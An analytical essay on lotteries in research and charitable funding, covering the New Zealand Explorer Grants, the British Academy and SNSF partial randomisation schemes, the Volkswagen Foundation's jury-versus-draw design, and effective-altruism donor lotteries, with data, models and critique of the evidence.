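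3. The proposal is fundable if a majority of the three agree that it meets all the criteria.
4. The council puts the fundable proposals in random order and works down the list, offering each up to NZ$150,000 over two years, until the budget runs out.
5. The council's governing body approves the awards.

In earlier years, a proposal went straight into the draw only if it had unanimous approval, and the committee met to discuss some of the others. The council has now abolished that meeting. This may reduce accuracy only slightly, because Carnes and Pier found that discussion increases agreement within a panel but not between panels. But the judgment of three people reading separately is still unreliable. If each of them independently reached the right verdict 70 percent of the time, the majority would be right only 78 percent of the time.

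The funder's outlook also affects which proposals enter the draw. In 2026 the council refused social science that looked only at the environmental, economic or cultural causes of ill health, unless the applicant could show how it would improve health or the health system.

Every fundable proposal is supposed to have an equal chance, but the governing body could also weigh government priorities and the balance of its portfolio when it made the final decision. If it ever passed over a proposal that had been drawn, the chances would no longer be equal.

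Seven of the 2026 winners work at the University of Auckland, and each received the full NZ$150,000, according to the university's *HRC grants $1m plus to health researchers with innovative ideas* (2026). One team will grow immune cells that recognise a patient's own tumour. Another wants pharmacists to handle HIV-prevention drugs from start to finish, and a third is building a directory of health services that suit LGBT elders. A panel would probably struggle to rank projects this different on one scale, which is a fair argument for not asking it to rank them.

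The scheme will continue for at least one more round. The Health Research Council of New Zealand's *Research Investment Plan 2026/27* (2026) provides for about 10 to 12 Explorer Grants in 2027, and the council will not apply its research priorities to them, which largely closes the loophole. The outlook after that is poor because the government has decided in principle to abolish the council and hand its funding decisions to a new body, Research Funding New Zealand, probably by the end of 2028. The Ministry of Health's announcement, carried in eHealthNews.nz's *Changes ahead for health research funding* (2026), lists aligning research money with government priorities as one aim of the reform. A draw is poorly suited to a government that wants more say over what it funds, and nothing in the council's plan commits the new body to keeping one.

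### How much does the draw decide?

Surprisingly little, in New Zealand. Liu and colleagues published the numbers for the first seven rounds:

| Round | Applications | Passed the bar | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 116 | 17 | 3 |
| 2014 | 24 | 6 | 4 |
| 2015 | 45 | 7 | 4 |
| 2016 | 38 | 9 | 9 |
| 2017 | 34 | 13 | 11 |
| 2018 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| 2019 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| Total | 394 | 86 | 56 |

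Over these years 338 applications failed. The panels rejected 308 of them, and the draw eliminated the other 30. In 2016 and 2018 the budget covered every application that had passed, so chance did not affect which ones were funded.

This means the scheme loses little quality. If the panels' verdicts work like scores and quality follows a normal distribution, drawing 56 winners from the best 86 gives up about 15 percent of the gain from choosing the best 56 outright. In the earlier worked example, where a funder draws a tenth of its applicants from the top 30 percent, it gives up a third of the equivalent gain.

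A quality bar reduces a lottery's benefits along with its drawbacks. Any prejudice or timidity among the assessors still fully affected the 308 applications they rejected. A funder that wants a lottery to protect odd ideas has to set the bar low enough for them to pass, and accept that more weak ideas will pass too.

The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has set a much lower bar for its Small Research Grants, and about 60 percent of applicants pass. If reviewers' scores have a 0.3 correlation with true quality, winners drawn from the top 60 percent would be on average 0.19 standard deviations better than the typical applicant, compared with 0.35 for the top 30 percent. This difference may not matter much for grants of up to £10,000.

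### Do applicants accept it?

The best evidence is a survey that the New Zealand council sent to all 325 people who had applied between 2013 and 2019. Liu and colleagues received 126 replies (39 percent). Of those who replied, 63 percent thought a lottery was acceptable for Explorer Grants and 25 percent did not. For other kinds of grant, only 40 percent thought a lottery was acceptable, 37 percent did not, and the rest were unsure.

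Among respondents from the 2013 to 2018 rounds, who knew the outcome of their applications, 78 percent of winners approved of the lottery, compared with 44 percent of those the panel had declined. Winners were also more likely to reply (61 percent, against 24 percent), so the headline figure overstates support for the lottery. If each group's respondents were typical of that group, weighting the groups by their actual size would put support among the 2013 to 2018 applicants at about 50 percent.

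The 50 respondents from the 2019 round answered before they knew their results. The published totals imply that 37 of them, or 74 percent, approved of the lottery. Their answers are probably a better guide to what people think of the rules when they enter, although those who dislike lotteries may already have stopped applying.

The most interesting opinions would come from applicants who passed the bar and then lost the draw, but only five of them replied. Three accepted a lottery for Explorer Grants, and none wanted one for other grants.

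Much of the support was conditional on the proposals in the draw being of similar merit. Ten respondents wanted the council to fund outstanding proposals directly and draw lots for the rest. The University of Leeds tried something closer to this when it distributed money for improving its research culture. *Sceptics and champions* (Davies and Ingram, 2025) describes how the university assessed 26 eligible applications and drew lots only among six in the upper middle, one of which won.

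Applicants, reviewers and moderators at Leeds saw modest gains in efficiency and in reducing bias, or at least the appearance of bias. They also worried that the draw was unfair, blunt and a threat to quality. Davies and Ingram recommend that funders share data on how much chance already affects ordinary peer review. This seems fair to me, since applicants can hardly compare a lottery with peer review if they believe peer review involves no luck. The trial had a single winner, so it can only show how people reacted.

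### Does it save anyone time?

Of the New Zealand respondents, 75 percent said the lottery made no difference to the time they spent applying, 16 percent said they spent less and 5 percent said they spent more. The median time they reported was ten days per application. Saving effort was expected to be the lottery's surest benefit. In Gross and Bergstrom's contest model, applicants work less hard for a place in a draw because it is worth less than a grant.

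Liu and colleagues suggest that this was because applicants still had to convince a panel. The high odds shown in the table are another reason. Someone who passed the bar had a 65 percent chance of funding over the seven rounds, so a place in the draw was worth nearly two-thirds of a grant. The contest model would predict only a modest saving at those odds, so the survey is a weak test of the model. A draw with longer odds might change behaviour more.

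At ten days each, the 394 applications took about 70 days of work per NZ$150,000 grant. The Australian proposals that Graves and colleagues studied took more than twice as long to write, but the grants were much larger, and applicants spent less than half as much time per dollar awarded. This crude comparison suggests that grant size and the strictness of the quality bar affect the amount of wasted work more than the draw does.

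Shorter forms may not save applicants time either. Liu and colleagues cite an Australian study in which applicants spent just as long after a funder shortened its application form. Perhaps they spend most of that time working out the idea.

Total effort may even have risen at the British Academy. The Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that its applicant pool grew by about 70 percent after it introduced the draw. Each applicant would have to spend 41 percent less time than before to keep the total constant. The same applies to reviewers, whose load rose from about 600 applications in a round before the change to over 1,100 in the latest one. Anna Vignoles, director of the Leverhulme Trust, which helps pay for the grants, said the trial had reduced reviewers' burden. This is plausible, because checking a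 proposal against a bar is quicker than ranking it, but she gave no figures.

### Who applies, and who wins?

The British Academy began its trial in 2022. Its Fellows, who are elected scholars, check each application against a quality threshold, and a draw picks the winners from those that pass. The first year brought 1,702 applications, 32 percent more than the year before, according to the British Academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023). After three years the Academy reported these changes:

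| Group | Share of applications, before → after | Share of awards, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | 13% → 19% | 11% → 17% |
| Black or Black British | 3% → 4% | 2% → 3% |
| Outside Oxford, Cambridge and London, or independent | no change reported | 85% → 87% |

Some of the winners came from institutions that the Academy had rarely or never supported, such as the universities of Abertay and Northampton. But the overall shift away from Oxford, Cambridge and London is tiny. Even with 500 awards in each period, chance would often move their share of awards by two percentage points.

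The change in ethnicity is larger, and could have come from more people from minorities applying, from higher success rates among those who did, or both. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* gives figures for the first four rounds. Non-white researchers rose from 25 to 35 percent of applicants, and from 19 to 34 percent of winners. If their chances relative to white applicants had stayed the same, their larger share of applicants would have raised them to about 27 percent of winners. So slightly more than half of the rise came from the change in who applied, and the rest came from their success rate nearly catching up with that of white applicants. By the same calculation, almost all of the rise for Asian applicants over the full three years came from the change in who applied.

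A draw can't favour anyone among the proposals that enter it, but the Fellows still decide which proposals enter, so the lottery may not be the reason the gap closed. The Fellows may have become more generous to minority applicants, or the new applicants may have been stronger. Separating these explanations requires each group's pass rate at the threshold before and after the change.

The growth in applications is even harder to attribute to the draw. British academia may have become more diverse anyway, other funding may have become scarcer, and the trial brought publicity. The British Academy also began giving unsuccessful applicants feedback at the same time, which it presented as one of the benefits of the new system. People may apply more readily if they know a rejection will at least teach them something. Comparing the years before and after 2022 cannot separate these possible effects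 from the effect of the draw.

Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, compared applicants for the Academy's small grants with applicants for two of its fellowships, which had no lottery. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the fellowships from the change in the small grants to remove whatever affected both. They found about 500 additional applicants a year. Numbers rose both at the research-intensive Russell Group universities and at others, and the rise was disproportionately large among Asian and British Asian researchers.

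This makes it much less likely that the growth reflects only a changing profession. The comparison still assumes that small grants and fellowships would otherwise have followed the same trend, which is doubtful because the schemes differ so much in size and purpose. It also cannot separate the effect of the draw from the effects of the publicity and feedback, which also came only with the small grants. The new system as a whole probably attracted more applicants, but how much the lottery itself contributed is unknown.

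Even so, attracting people who had assumed they had no chance is a separate benefit from choosing fairly among those who already apply, because a panel cannot fund someone who never applies.

### Does winning the draw make researchers more productive?

A lottery gives the funder a randomized experiment on the effect of its grants. Winners and losers have passed the same bar, and chance alone decided which were funded, so any later difference beyond what chance would produce is an effect of the money. When a panel picks the winners, they were probably stronger to begin with, so nobody can tell how much of their later success the grant caused.

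HERC, the Health Economics Research Centre at Oxford, took part in the first study to use the Explorer Grants in this way, *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (2024). It covers 88 researchers, whose work the team followed for an average of 3.8 years. The results are rate ratios, which divide the winners' rate of output by the losers', so that 1 means no difference:

| Outcome | Rate ratio | 95% credible interval |
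|---|---|---|
| Publications | 0.95 | 0.67 to 1.39 |
| Citations | 1.06 | 0.79 to 1.43 |

The best estimate is that winners published 5 percent less than losers and received 6 percent more citations. Under the study's statistical model, there is a 95 percent probability that the true effect on publications lies between a third less output and 39 percent more. A grant is therefore unlikely to double a researcher's output, but it could easily raise output by an amount any funder would welcome, or reduce it. Philip Clarke, one of the researchers, called the results inconclusive and the study a proof of concept.

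A small effect would not be surprising. Until 2026 the grants seem to have covered only working expenses, so winners and losers both needed a salary from elsewhere. Losers could also apply again or find other money. And a researcher's total output is an insensitive measure of one project's effect. If someone writes 20 papers in four years and the grant leads to one more, the rate ratio is 1.05, which is too small an effect for a study of this size to detect.

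No one in the study won by a panel's choice, so the result can't show that lotteries do no worse than panels. All 88 researchers faced the same selection, and the study compared those who got the money with those who didn't. If the grants made no difference to output, then by that measure it wouldn't matter how the council picked the winners.

The sample is small partly because only 30 applications had lost the draw up to 2019. None lost in the 2016 and 2018 rounds, so those winners had no losers to be compared with. Far more applicants lose the British Academy's draw, which Clarke and his colleague Adrian Barnett are analysing. The Academy has extended its trial to 2028 because grants that last up to two years had not had time to show results.

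Barnett and Clarke also co-wrote the Australian study of panels with Graves and colleagues, and the New Zealand survey, which ended by supporting wider use of lotteries. They have published results that count against lotteries, such as the lack of time savings. But much of the evidence in this area comes from a few people, and it would be more convincing if others replicated it.

### Putting a jury and a draw side by side

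To find out whether a panel picks better projects than a lottery, a funder has to use both on the same set of proposals. The Volkswagen Foundation did so in "Experiment!", a programme of small grants for risky ideas in the natural and life sciences and engineering. According to the foundation, from 2017 staff reduced each round's applications to a shortlist of 80 to 120. Two members of an outside jury then judged whether each shortlisted proposal was good enough to fund, and the jury met to choose the best 15 to 20. Every proposal judged good enough, including those the jury had already chosen, also entered a lottery.

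The foundation cleverly left the jury's favourites in the draw, so the drawn proposals were a fair sample of everything above the bar. Removing them would have limited the draw to proposals the jury had rejected and made the lottery look worse than it is. Anyone who compares the two groups should count a proposal that both methods picked in both groups.

The Volkswagen Foundation found that drawing lots eases the work of reviewers who have to separate many proposals of equally high rank. It also thinks that a draw can make the grantees more diverse. But DORA (2025), an initiative to reform how institutions assess research, notes that the staff's first selection was slow because there were so many applications.

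Röbbecke and Simon (2020), in *Die Macht des Zufalls* ("The Power of Chance"), presented early data from research that accompanied the programme, covering grant-holders' views of risky research and of the draw, and how selective peer review was. Three years after the first draw, it was too early to judge what the projects had achieved. The most important comparison for choosing between panels and lotteries is between the later results of the jury's picks and those of the drawn projects. With only 15 to 20 jury picks in a round, detecting anything but a very large difference would take several rounds.

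## What happens when lots are drawn only for proposals too close to rank?

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) funds the proposals its panels rank highest, and draws lots only when the money runs out in the middle of a group that the panel cannot tell apart. This leaves less to chance than the approach of the funders in New Zealand and Britain, which put every proposal above a quality bar into a draw. The SNSF is Switzerland's main public research funder and spends around a billion francs a year, according to its *Evaluation enhanced and standardised*, so even a narrow draw decides many grants.

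### From one fellowship to every scheme

The SNSF piloted this tie-break lottery from 2018 to 2020 in Postdoc.Mobility, which pays recent PhD graduates to spend up to two years at an institution abroad. In 2021 it allowed panels in all its schemes to draw lots. SNSF's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker* explains that when proposals are equally good, evaluators may fall back on subconscious preferences about an applicant's background, risk, or interdisciplinary work.

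Staff or panel members write the tied proposals' numbers on slips of paper, put each slip in an opaque capsule, and pull the capsules one by one from a clear bowl while a camera records the process. Applicants learn from their decision letters that their case was decided by lot. The process is open because Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court held in 2011 that random decisions must be transparent and credible. The first draw in the main scheme for research projects, in March 2021, involved 9 of 278 proposals.

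During the pilot, panels could draw lots when they failed to reach a decision. This meant that a tired panel could declare a tie early, while a stubborn one could keep arguing when it was really guessing. Since 2022 the SNSF has used a statistical model to find ties. SNSF's *Guidelines for reviewers and referees* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. In most schemes, at least two outside experts review each proposal. Two panel members then assess the proposal and the reviews, and each recommends a grade from 1 to 9.
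2. The panel may set aside clearly weak proposals, and sometimes outstanding ones, without discussion. It should normally discuss at least half of them.
3. After discussing a proposal, every panel member grades it from 1 to 9. Nobody sees the other votes until everyone has voted.
4. The model turns the votes into a ranking.
5. The SNSF compares the ranking with the budget. If the funding line falls within a group of similar quality, it draws lots or funds none of the group.

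The secret vote matters for the fourth step because a single grade agreed on by the panel would give the model no information about how sure its members were.

### What does a panel meeting add?

In *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications*, Bieri, Roser and colleagues (2021) used the pilot to test whether panels needed to meet. They looked at 134 applications from August 2019. Two panel members had scored each application on a six-point scale, and the SNSF had used these scores to fund 37 and reject 30. Panels met to discuss the remaining 67.

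The researchers then simulated a procedure without meetings. They averaged either the two panel members' scores or those two scores and an outside expert's, and funded applications from the highest average down. They drew lots when applications were tied at the funding cutoff.

| | With meeting (official) | Three reviewers, no meeting | Two reviewers, no meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same result as official decision, all 134 | | 80.6% | 86.6% |
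| Same result, the 67 discussed | | 64.2% | 73.1% |
| Applications in the draw | 8 (6.0%) | 19 (14.2%) | 23 (17.2%) |

Bieri and colleagues call agreement above 80 percent remarkable, because earlier studies found that two independent panels agreed on 65 to 83 percent of decisions. But the two procedures here were far from independent. Both used the same two panel members' scores, which had already determined the outcome of the 67 applications that never reached a meeting.

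The other 67 applications are a better test. About half of them won funding, so two unrelated sets of decisions would match about 50 percent of the time. The actual agreement was 64 percent, which isn't much higher. The meetings therefore changed many decisions about middling applications, but the study couldn't measure whether those changes were improvements.

Going without meetings would have saved about US$91,000 across the two 2019 calls, or 55 percent of the evaluation costs, and 31 hours of meetings. The savings come from dropping the discussion rather than from drawing lots. Without discussion, more proposals enter the draw, because averages of two or three scores on a six-point scale often tie.

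Women also did slightly better when panels met. Of the 48 women who applied, 29 won under the official procedure, compared with 27 and 25 in the two simulations. These differences are tiny, but Bieri and colleagues suggest that panels may have considered gender because the SNSF wanted to support women in research. If so, a draw would prevent such deliberate correction as well as unconscious prejudice.

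### How the model finds a tie

Egger, the head of the research council, also helped develop the model. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) presents the model and tests it on the six-point scale then in use.

Ranking proposals by their average vote is unfair when some panel members are stricter than others and not every member votes on every proposal. Suppose two members would each give two proposals a 7, and a stricter member would give both a 4. If a conflict of interest keeps the stricter member from voting on one, that proposal averages 7 and the other averages 6, although the panel thinks equally well of both.

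The model therefore splits each vote into parts:

vote = overall average + θ + λ + error

Here θ is the proposal's quality relative to the average, λ reflects how strict or lenient the voter is, and the error covers everything else that makes votes vary. This is a Bayesian hierarchical model. "Hierarchical" means it also estimates how much quality varies between proposals and how much strictness varies between votes, and uses those estimates to estimate each θ. "Bayesian" means it gives a probability for every possible value of θ instead of a single best guess. If few people voted on a proposal, the plausible values of its θ are more spread out.

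The next step compares each proposal with every other one:

expected rank = 1 + the sum, over all other proposals, of the probability that the other one is at least as good

This is the same as averaging all the ranks a proposal might truly have, weighted by how probable each rank is. Take five proposals and enough money for two, and suppose the votes lead to these probabilities:

| Proposal | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Expected rank | 50% credible interval |
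|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 1.25 | 1 to 1 |
| B | 12% | 40% | 30% | 18% | 0% | 2.54 | 2 to 3 |
| C | 8% | 30% | 40% | 22% | 0% | 2.76 | 2 to 3 |
| D | 0% | 15% | 23% | 53% | 9% | 3.56 | 3 to 4 |
| E | 0% | 0% | 2% | 7% | 91% | 4.89 | 5 to 5 |

Proposal B's expected rank is 0.12 × 1 + 0.40 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.18 × 4 = 2.54. A credible interval is a range that contains the true value with a given probability, if the model is right. The 50 percent interval in the last column leaves out the best and worst quarters of a proposal's plausible ranks.

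The provisional funding line is the expected rank of the last proposal that the budget covers. With money for two proposals, that is B, so the line is at 2.54. A wins outright because its whole interval is better than the line, and D and E lose because theirs are entirely worse. The intervals of B and C both cross the line, so they draw lots for the remaining grant. With money for three, the line would move to 2.76 and the same two intervals would cross it, but B and C would both be funded without a draw because two grants would remain.

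The width of the interval determines which proposals enter the draw. An 80 percent interval for proposal D would run from 2 to 4, so D would join B and C in the draw and have a one in three chance of winning. Heyard and colleagues call the 50 percent figure "a political choice", which they made to keep the draws small because lotteries are controversial.

They tried the method on the Postdoc.Mobility round of February 2020, in which five panels discussed 79 proposals. Under the model, the humanities, social sciences and biology panels needed no draw. The medicine panel and the science, technology, engineering and mathematics panel each needed a draw among four proposals for two places.

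They also simulated 500 contests in which they knew the true order of 50 proposals. The typical error in a proposal's rank (root mean squared error) was about 2.1 places with simple averages and 1.9 with their recommended version of the model. Correcting for strict and lenient voters helps only slightly, so the main difference in practice is that close proposals enter a draw.

The intervals probably understate the uncertainty, because the model uses the votes of a single panel whose members have all just heard the same discussion. Agreement within the SNSF's panels for research projects was high, at 0.82 to 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but a different panel might have agreed just as closely on a different ranking, as in Carnes and Pier's study of NIH panels. If the model accounted for differences between panels, more proposals would go into the draw.

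Proposals that split the panel get no special treatment either, at least in the recommended version. That version assumes the same error variance for every proposal, so one with votes of 9, 9, 4 and 4 has about the same uncertainty as one with four votes close to 6.5. A donor who practises hits-based giving might be more interested in the first proposal, which two experts thought superb.

### How often does chance decide?

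The SNSF commissioned three consultancies, CultureBase, Different Angles and SIRIS Academic, to assess the new procedure after about two years. Their *Evaluation of the Unified Evaluation Procedure and standardised CV format* (2024) covers 3,137 proposals that 55 panels discussed. Panels had set aside another 1,246 before discussion. The consultants also received survey replies from 2,004 applicants, 175 panel members and 996 external reviewers, with response rates between 17 and 25 percent across the three groups.

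About 8 percent of the discussed proposals, or 6 percent of all those submitted, entered a draw. Of these, 60 percent won. In interviews, however, several panel members said that lots should decide about 5 to 10 percent of grants, but that the actual figure could be 25 to 33 percent.

Some panel members blamed their colleagues' grading for the number of proposals too close to rank. The SNSF tells evaluators to start from a 5 and move up or down, but one panel member thought very low grades were offensive to people who had worked so hard on their proposals. Another said that most people give a 7 unless a proposal is terrible. If nearly everyone uses only the top of the scale, the proposals' averages bunch together, their intervals overlap, and more of those intervals cross the funding line. Evaluators did favor high grades, as 55 percent of the 39,998 votes in the analysis were a 7, 8 or 9.

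The consultants nevertheless found the fear of large draws largely unfounded, mainly because the average share of proposals entering a draw was well within the range that panel members wanted. Part of the misunderstanding may come from panel members remembering only the proposals they discussed. In the Postdoc.Mobility panels for the humanities and social sciences, draws included 16 percent of the proposals discussed but only 6 percent of those submitted.

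Grading habits are only one cause of bunching. When a panel sets aside the weakest and strongest proposals before it meets, the remaining ones are closer together. The consultants found more bunching in schemes where panels discussed a smaller share of proposals.

Bunched scores tend to enlarge the draw, as panel members suspected. In one humanities and social sciences fellowship panel, 57 percent of average scores were within half a point of the funding line, and 29 percent of the discussed proposals entered the draw. In a panel for research projects in the same fields, the figures were 12 percent and 1 percent. But a fellowship panel in mathematics, natural sciences and engineering had 76 percent of its scores within half a point of the line and held no draw. A panel with many scores near the line can avoid a draw if the line falls in a gap between proposals, or if the money covers all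 the proposals that are too close to rank.

"Largely unfounded" is fair for the average panel, but too dismissive of what some panel members saw. According to the consultants' own supplement, more than 10 percent of discussed proposals entered the draw in 15 of the 55 panels, and more than 25 percent did in three. Someone who reported a quarter or more may have sat on one of those three. The consultants also compared the panel members' target of 5 to 10 percent with the share of proposals that enter a draw, but the target referred to the share of grants decided by draw. That share was 9 percent, near the top of the range.

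These doubts matter because the procedure depends on panel members voting honestly. A member who dislikes lotteries can exaggerate the differences between proposals to make a draw less likely. Among survey respondents, 70 percent of panel members, 84 percent of external reviewers and 52 percent of applicants were confident that the procedure as a whole supports a fair evaluation. Only 62 percent of panel members said they understood the Bayesian ranking at least reasonably well, the lowest figure for any stage.

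CultureBase, Different Angles and SIRIS Academic recommend that the SNSF explain the method better. This would help people who overestimate the size of the draw, but would do little for someone whose panel left 29 percent of its proposals to chance. The consultants also suggest that the SNSF look into the width of the interval, and narrowing it would reduce that percentage.

### How much does a tie-break change?

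The consultants also worked out what would have happened if the SNSF had ranked proposals by average vote. Of the proposals that the SNSF funded outright, 99.8 percent would still have won outright. The results differ almost entirely for proposals that entered the draw. About 3.3 percent of the discussed proposals had to enter it although their averages would have won them a grant, and 3.7 percent got a chance they would not otherwise have had. If each had a 60 percent chance of winning the draw, about 1 percent of the discussed proposals lost a grant because of it and 2 percent gained one.

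So a tie-break lottery lowers quality very little. In the earlier example of a funder with 1,000 proposals and 100 grants, suppose that 6 percent of the proposals enter a draw around the funding line and 60 percent of those win, as in Switzerland. The funder then loses about 1.5 percent of the gain from choosing, compared with a third if it draws all its winners from the top 300.

Drawing lots only for close cases also saves very little effort. Applicants still write the same proposals, and reviewers still read them. Heyard and colleagues expected the method to avoid long discussions about close cases, but under the 2022 procedure the panel has discussed and graded every contender before anyone draws the funding line, so the lottery avoids only further argument about the last few places.

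As one panel member told the consultants, a panel is most likely to invent reasons during that argument. When the evidence can't separate two proposals, a draw is at least honest, and it stops a persuasive panel member from winning funding for a favourite. But the panel's priorities determine which proposals get close to the funding line. The model corrects for a voter who is strict with everyone, but not for one who dislikes a particular topic, and if the whole panel dislikes it, the proposal just gets a low rank. A tie-break lottery would therefore do nothing about the shared outlook that critics see among existential-risk funders.

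Researchers could still use the Swiss draws to study what grants achieve. The consultants' percentages imply about 150 winners and 100 losers, considerably more than the 88 researchers in the New Zealand study. However, losers can try again quickly. SNSF's *Greater demand, fewer financial resources* announced a limit of one project proposal per applicant every 12 months, starting with the call that closes in April 2026, and exempted proposals that lost a draw. The exemption is fair to applicants, but if many losers win a grant on their next attempt, researchers will learn less about the effect of the first grant from comparing the two groups later.

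## What does a donor lottery change?

A donor lottery pools several donors' gifts and randomly picks one donor to direct the money, with odds proportional to what each gave. The lotteries in New Zealand, Britain and Switzerland instead pick which projects get money.

Carl Shulman, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, first set out the idea in 2016 and helped run the first draw early the next year, according to the EA Forum's *Donor lotteries*. Someone with $1,000 to give faces three problems. Hundreds of hours of research would take time worth more than the gift, charities have little reason to spend an afternoon answering the donor's questions, and $1,000 won't pay for a new employee. If the donor swaps the gift for a 1 percent chance of directing $100,000, they only need to do the research if they win, and all three problems are smaller with that much money. A casino or a risky investment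 could in principle offer the same odds, but a casino takes a cut.

### When is research worth paying for?

Suppose a donor has $10,000, and research costing $4,000 would make each dollar do 20 percent more good. For someone giving directly, the research adds the equivalent of $2,000 and costs twice that, so it isn't worth doing. With a 10 percent chance of directing $100,000, the donor pays for research only after winning, when it adds $20,000. The expected gain is

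0.1 × ($20,000 − $4,000) = $1,600

If ten such donors each did their own research, they would spend $40,000 in total to gain $20,000. In a lottery, only the winner would do the research, spending $4,000 for the same $20,000 gain.

More generally, let g be the gift, B the pot, C the cost of the research and r the improvement it brings. The chance of winning is g/B, so

expected gain = (g/B) × (rB − C) = g × (r − C/B)

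Research is worth its cost only if the pot is larger than C/r, which is $20,000 here. Above that, the gain rises with the pot but never exceeds g × r, or $2,000. The gain is $1,600 with a $100,000 pot, $1,920 with a $500,000 pot and $1,980 with a $2 million pot. Very large pots therefore add little unless they justify much deeper research or fund projects that a smaller pot could not. Shulman suggested that small donors aim for between $50,000 and $500,000.

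All of this depends on r, and the 20 percent figure is invented. A lottery winner's choice should be compared with the best thing a donor can do without any research, such as giving to a professionally managed fund, and it may not be better.

### How a draw works

The first lottery ran through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity whose holder recommends where the money goes. Entrants gave to another donor's account, and he promised to follow the winner's wishes. The charity had the final legal say, so entrants relied on the donor's reputation and the charity's usual practice. He also published a cryptographic hash of the terms, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the text after the draw.

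In later lotteries, a wealthy backer called the benefactor guaranteed a fixed pot. The benefactor covered whatever the entrants didn't and held a matching share of the tickets. The winning number came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes a long random number every minute. The organisers announced in advance which minute would count and used the first ten hexadecimal digits of that minute's number, which give a whole number between 0 and 1,099,511,627,775.

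Giving What We Can's *Donor Lotteries In Depth* works through an example with a $100,000 pot:

| Entrant | Gift | Chance | Winning numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | $20,000 | 20% | 0 to 219,902,325,554 |
| Bob | $10,000 | 10% | 219,902,325,555 to 329,853,488,331 |
| Carol | $30,000 | 30% | 329,853,488,332 to 659,706,976,664 |
| Benefactor | covers $40,000 | 40% | 659,706,976,665 to 1,099,511,627,775 |

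The number is 12,850,560,206, so Alice directs $100,000, of which $40,000 is the benefactor's. If a fourth person entered with $50,000, the last $10,000 would go into a second pot of $100,000, and the benefactor would cover the other $90,000. An entrant's chance of winning therefore always equals their gift divided by the size of the pot, however many people enter, and the benefactor never has more than one pot's worth at stake.

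### From $45,650 to $2 million and back

| Draw | Pots | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | $45,650 | Tim Telleen-Lawton |
| January 2018 | $100,000 | Adam Gleave |
| January 2019 | $500,000 and $100,000 | Ross Rheingans-Yoo (larger pot), benefactor (smaller) |
| January 2020 | $500,000 and $100,000 | entrants |
| January 2021 | $500,000, $100,000 and $20,000 | apparently entrants |
| January 2022 | $2 million, $500,000 and $100,000 | apparently entrants |
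| January 2023 | $2 million, $500,000 and $100,000 | benefactor (all three) |
| January 2024 | $100,000 | apparently an entrant |
| January 2025 | $200,000 | an anonymous entrant |

The 18 people in the first draw gave between $100 and $5,050 each. As *Donor lottery details* explains, the organiser had planned a $100,000 pot and a 1 percent fee for his risk. Shortly before the draw, he dropped the fee and cut the pot to the $45,650 that entrants had given, which guaranteed that one of them would win. Running the lottery took him three or four hours.

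EA Funds ran later lotteries and, at the end of 2021, handed them over to Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. The dates and pots from 2018 onwards come from Giving What We Can's *Donor Lottery*, and the pots total $7.42 million. But Giving What We Can's *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025) puts total winnings over the same 16 draws at $4.7 million. Subtracting the four pots that went to the benefactor leaves $4.72 million, so entrants seem to have won nearly all the others.

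The pots grew faster than demand did. In *The 2022 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open*, Kuhn and Baka (2022) offered three pots for the January 2023 draw. According to an update, the benefactor had a 74 percent chance of winning the $100,000 pot and a 96.6 percent chance of winning the $2 million pot, which means entrants had put in only about $26,000 and $68,000 respectively. The benefactor won all three pots, which was the most likely result.

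The benefactor then stopped providing money, for private reasons that the organisers said were unrelated to the lottery's merits. The next season's pot was $100,000. A year later, *The 2024 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open* (Baka, Kuhn and Buonanno, 2024) reported that the organisers had enough backing for a $200,000 pot but were still looking for new backers. That year, 21 donors gave $108,578, slightly more than half the pot.

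That was Giving What We Can's last draw. In April 2025 it dropped the lottery along with nine other projects to concentrate on its pledge, and said it was talking to EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism about taking the lottery over. That December, Lorenzo Buonanno told someone asking about a 2025 lottery that Giving What We Can would not run one, but that people could organise their own, as the first group had.

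### What the winners funded

Only the three earliest winners seem to have published full accounts of their decisions. One of them clearly funded existential-risk work.

Adam Gleave, who won the $100,000 pot in January 2018, supported ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to feed people if a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption blocks out the sun. ALLFED was then very young, and Gleave reviewed it from scratch. He wrote *2017 donor lottery report* (Gleave, 2018) mainly for other donors, because several of the organisations he chose still needed money.

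Telleen-Lawton's grants had a looser connection to existential risk. In 2017 he gave $25,000 to the Czech Association for Effective Altruism, a volunteer group that used the money to hire its first full-time employee. After talking to one of the group's leaders, he estimates in his *Donor Lottery Debrief* (2020) that hiring anyone would have taken at least eight months longer without the grant. The group later co-organised a summer school and a research programme on AI safety, so some of this money probably helped existential-risk work indirectly. In 2020 he gave $23,500 to Epidemic Forecasting, which combined disease models with forecasters' judgements to advise governments on Covid-19.

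Rheingans-Yoo, a trader in Hong Kong, had $500,000 and expected to spend it mostly on the far future or on building up effective altruism. His first round funded neither. His *2018-19 Donor Lottery Report, pt. 1* describes grants of $120,000 and $45,000 to the European and Asia–Pacific branches of the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to farmed meat. His second round went to neglected responses to Covid-19.

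He mostly agreed that the far future mattered, but decided against funding work on it. He found that several large donors already knew the main organisations, and he expected people with new cryptocurrency fortunes to add more money. That forecast turned out partly wrong after FTX collapsed. He also lived far from the effective-altruist communities in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and didn't think he could judge small projects as well as people there. He considered giving to the Long-Term Future Fund, but found its grants just as hard to evaluate.

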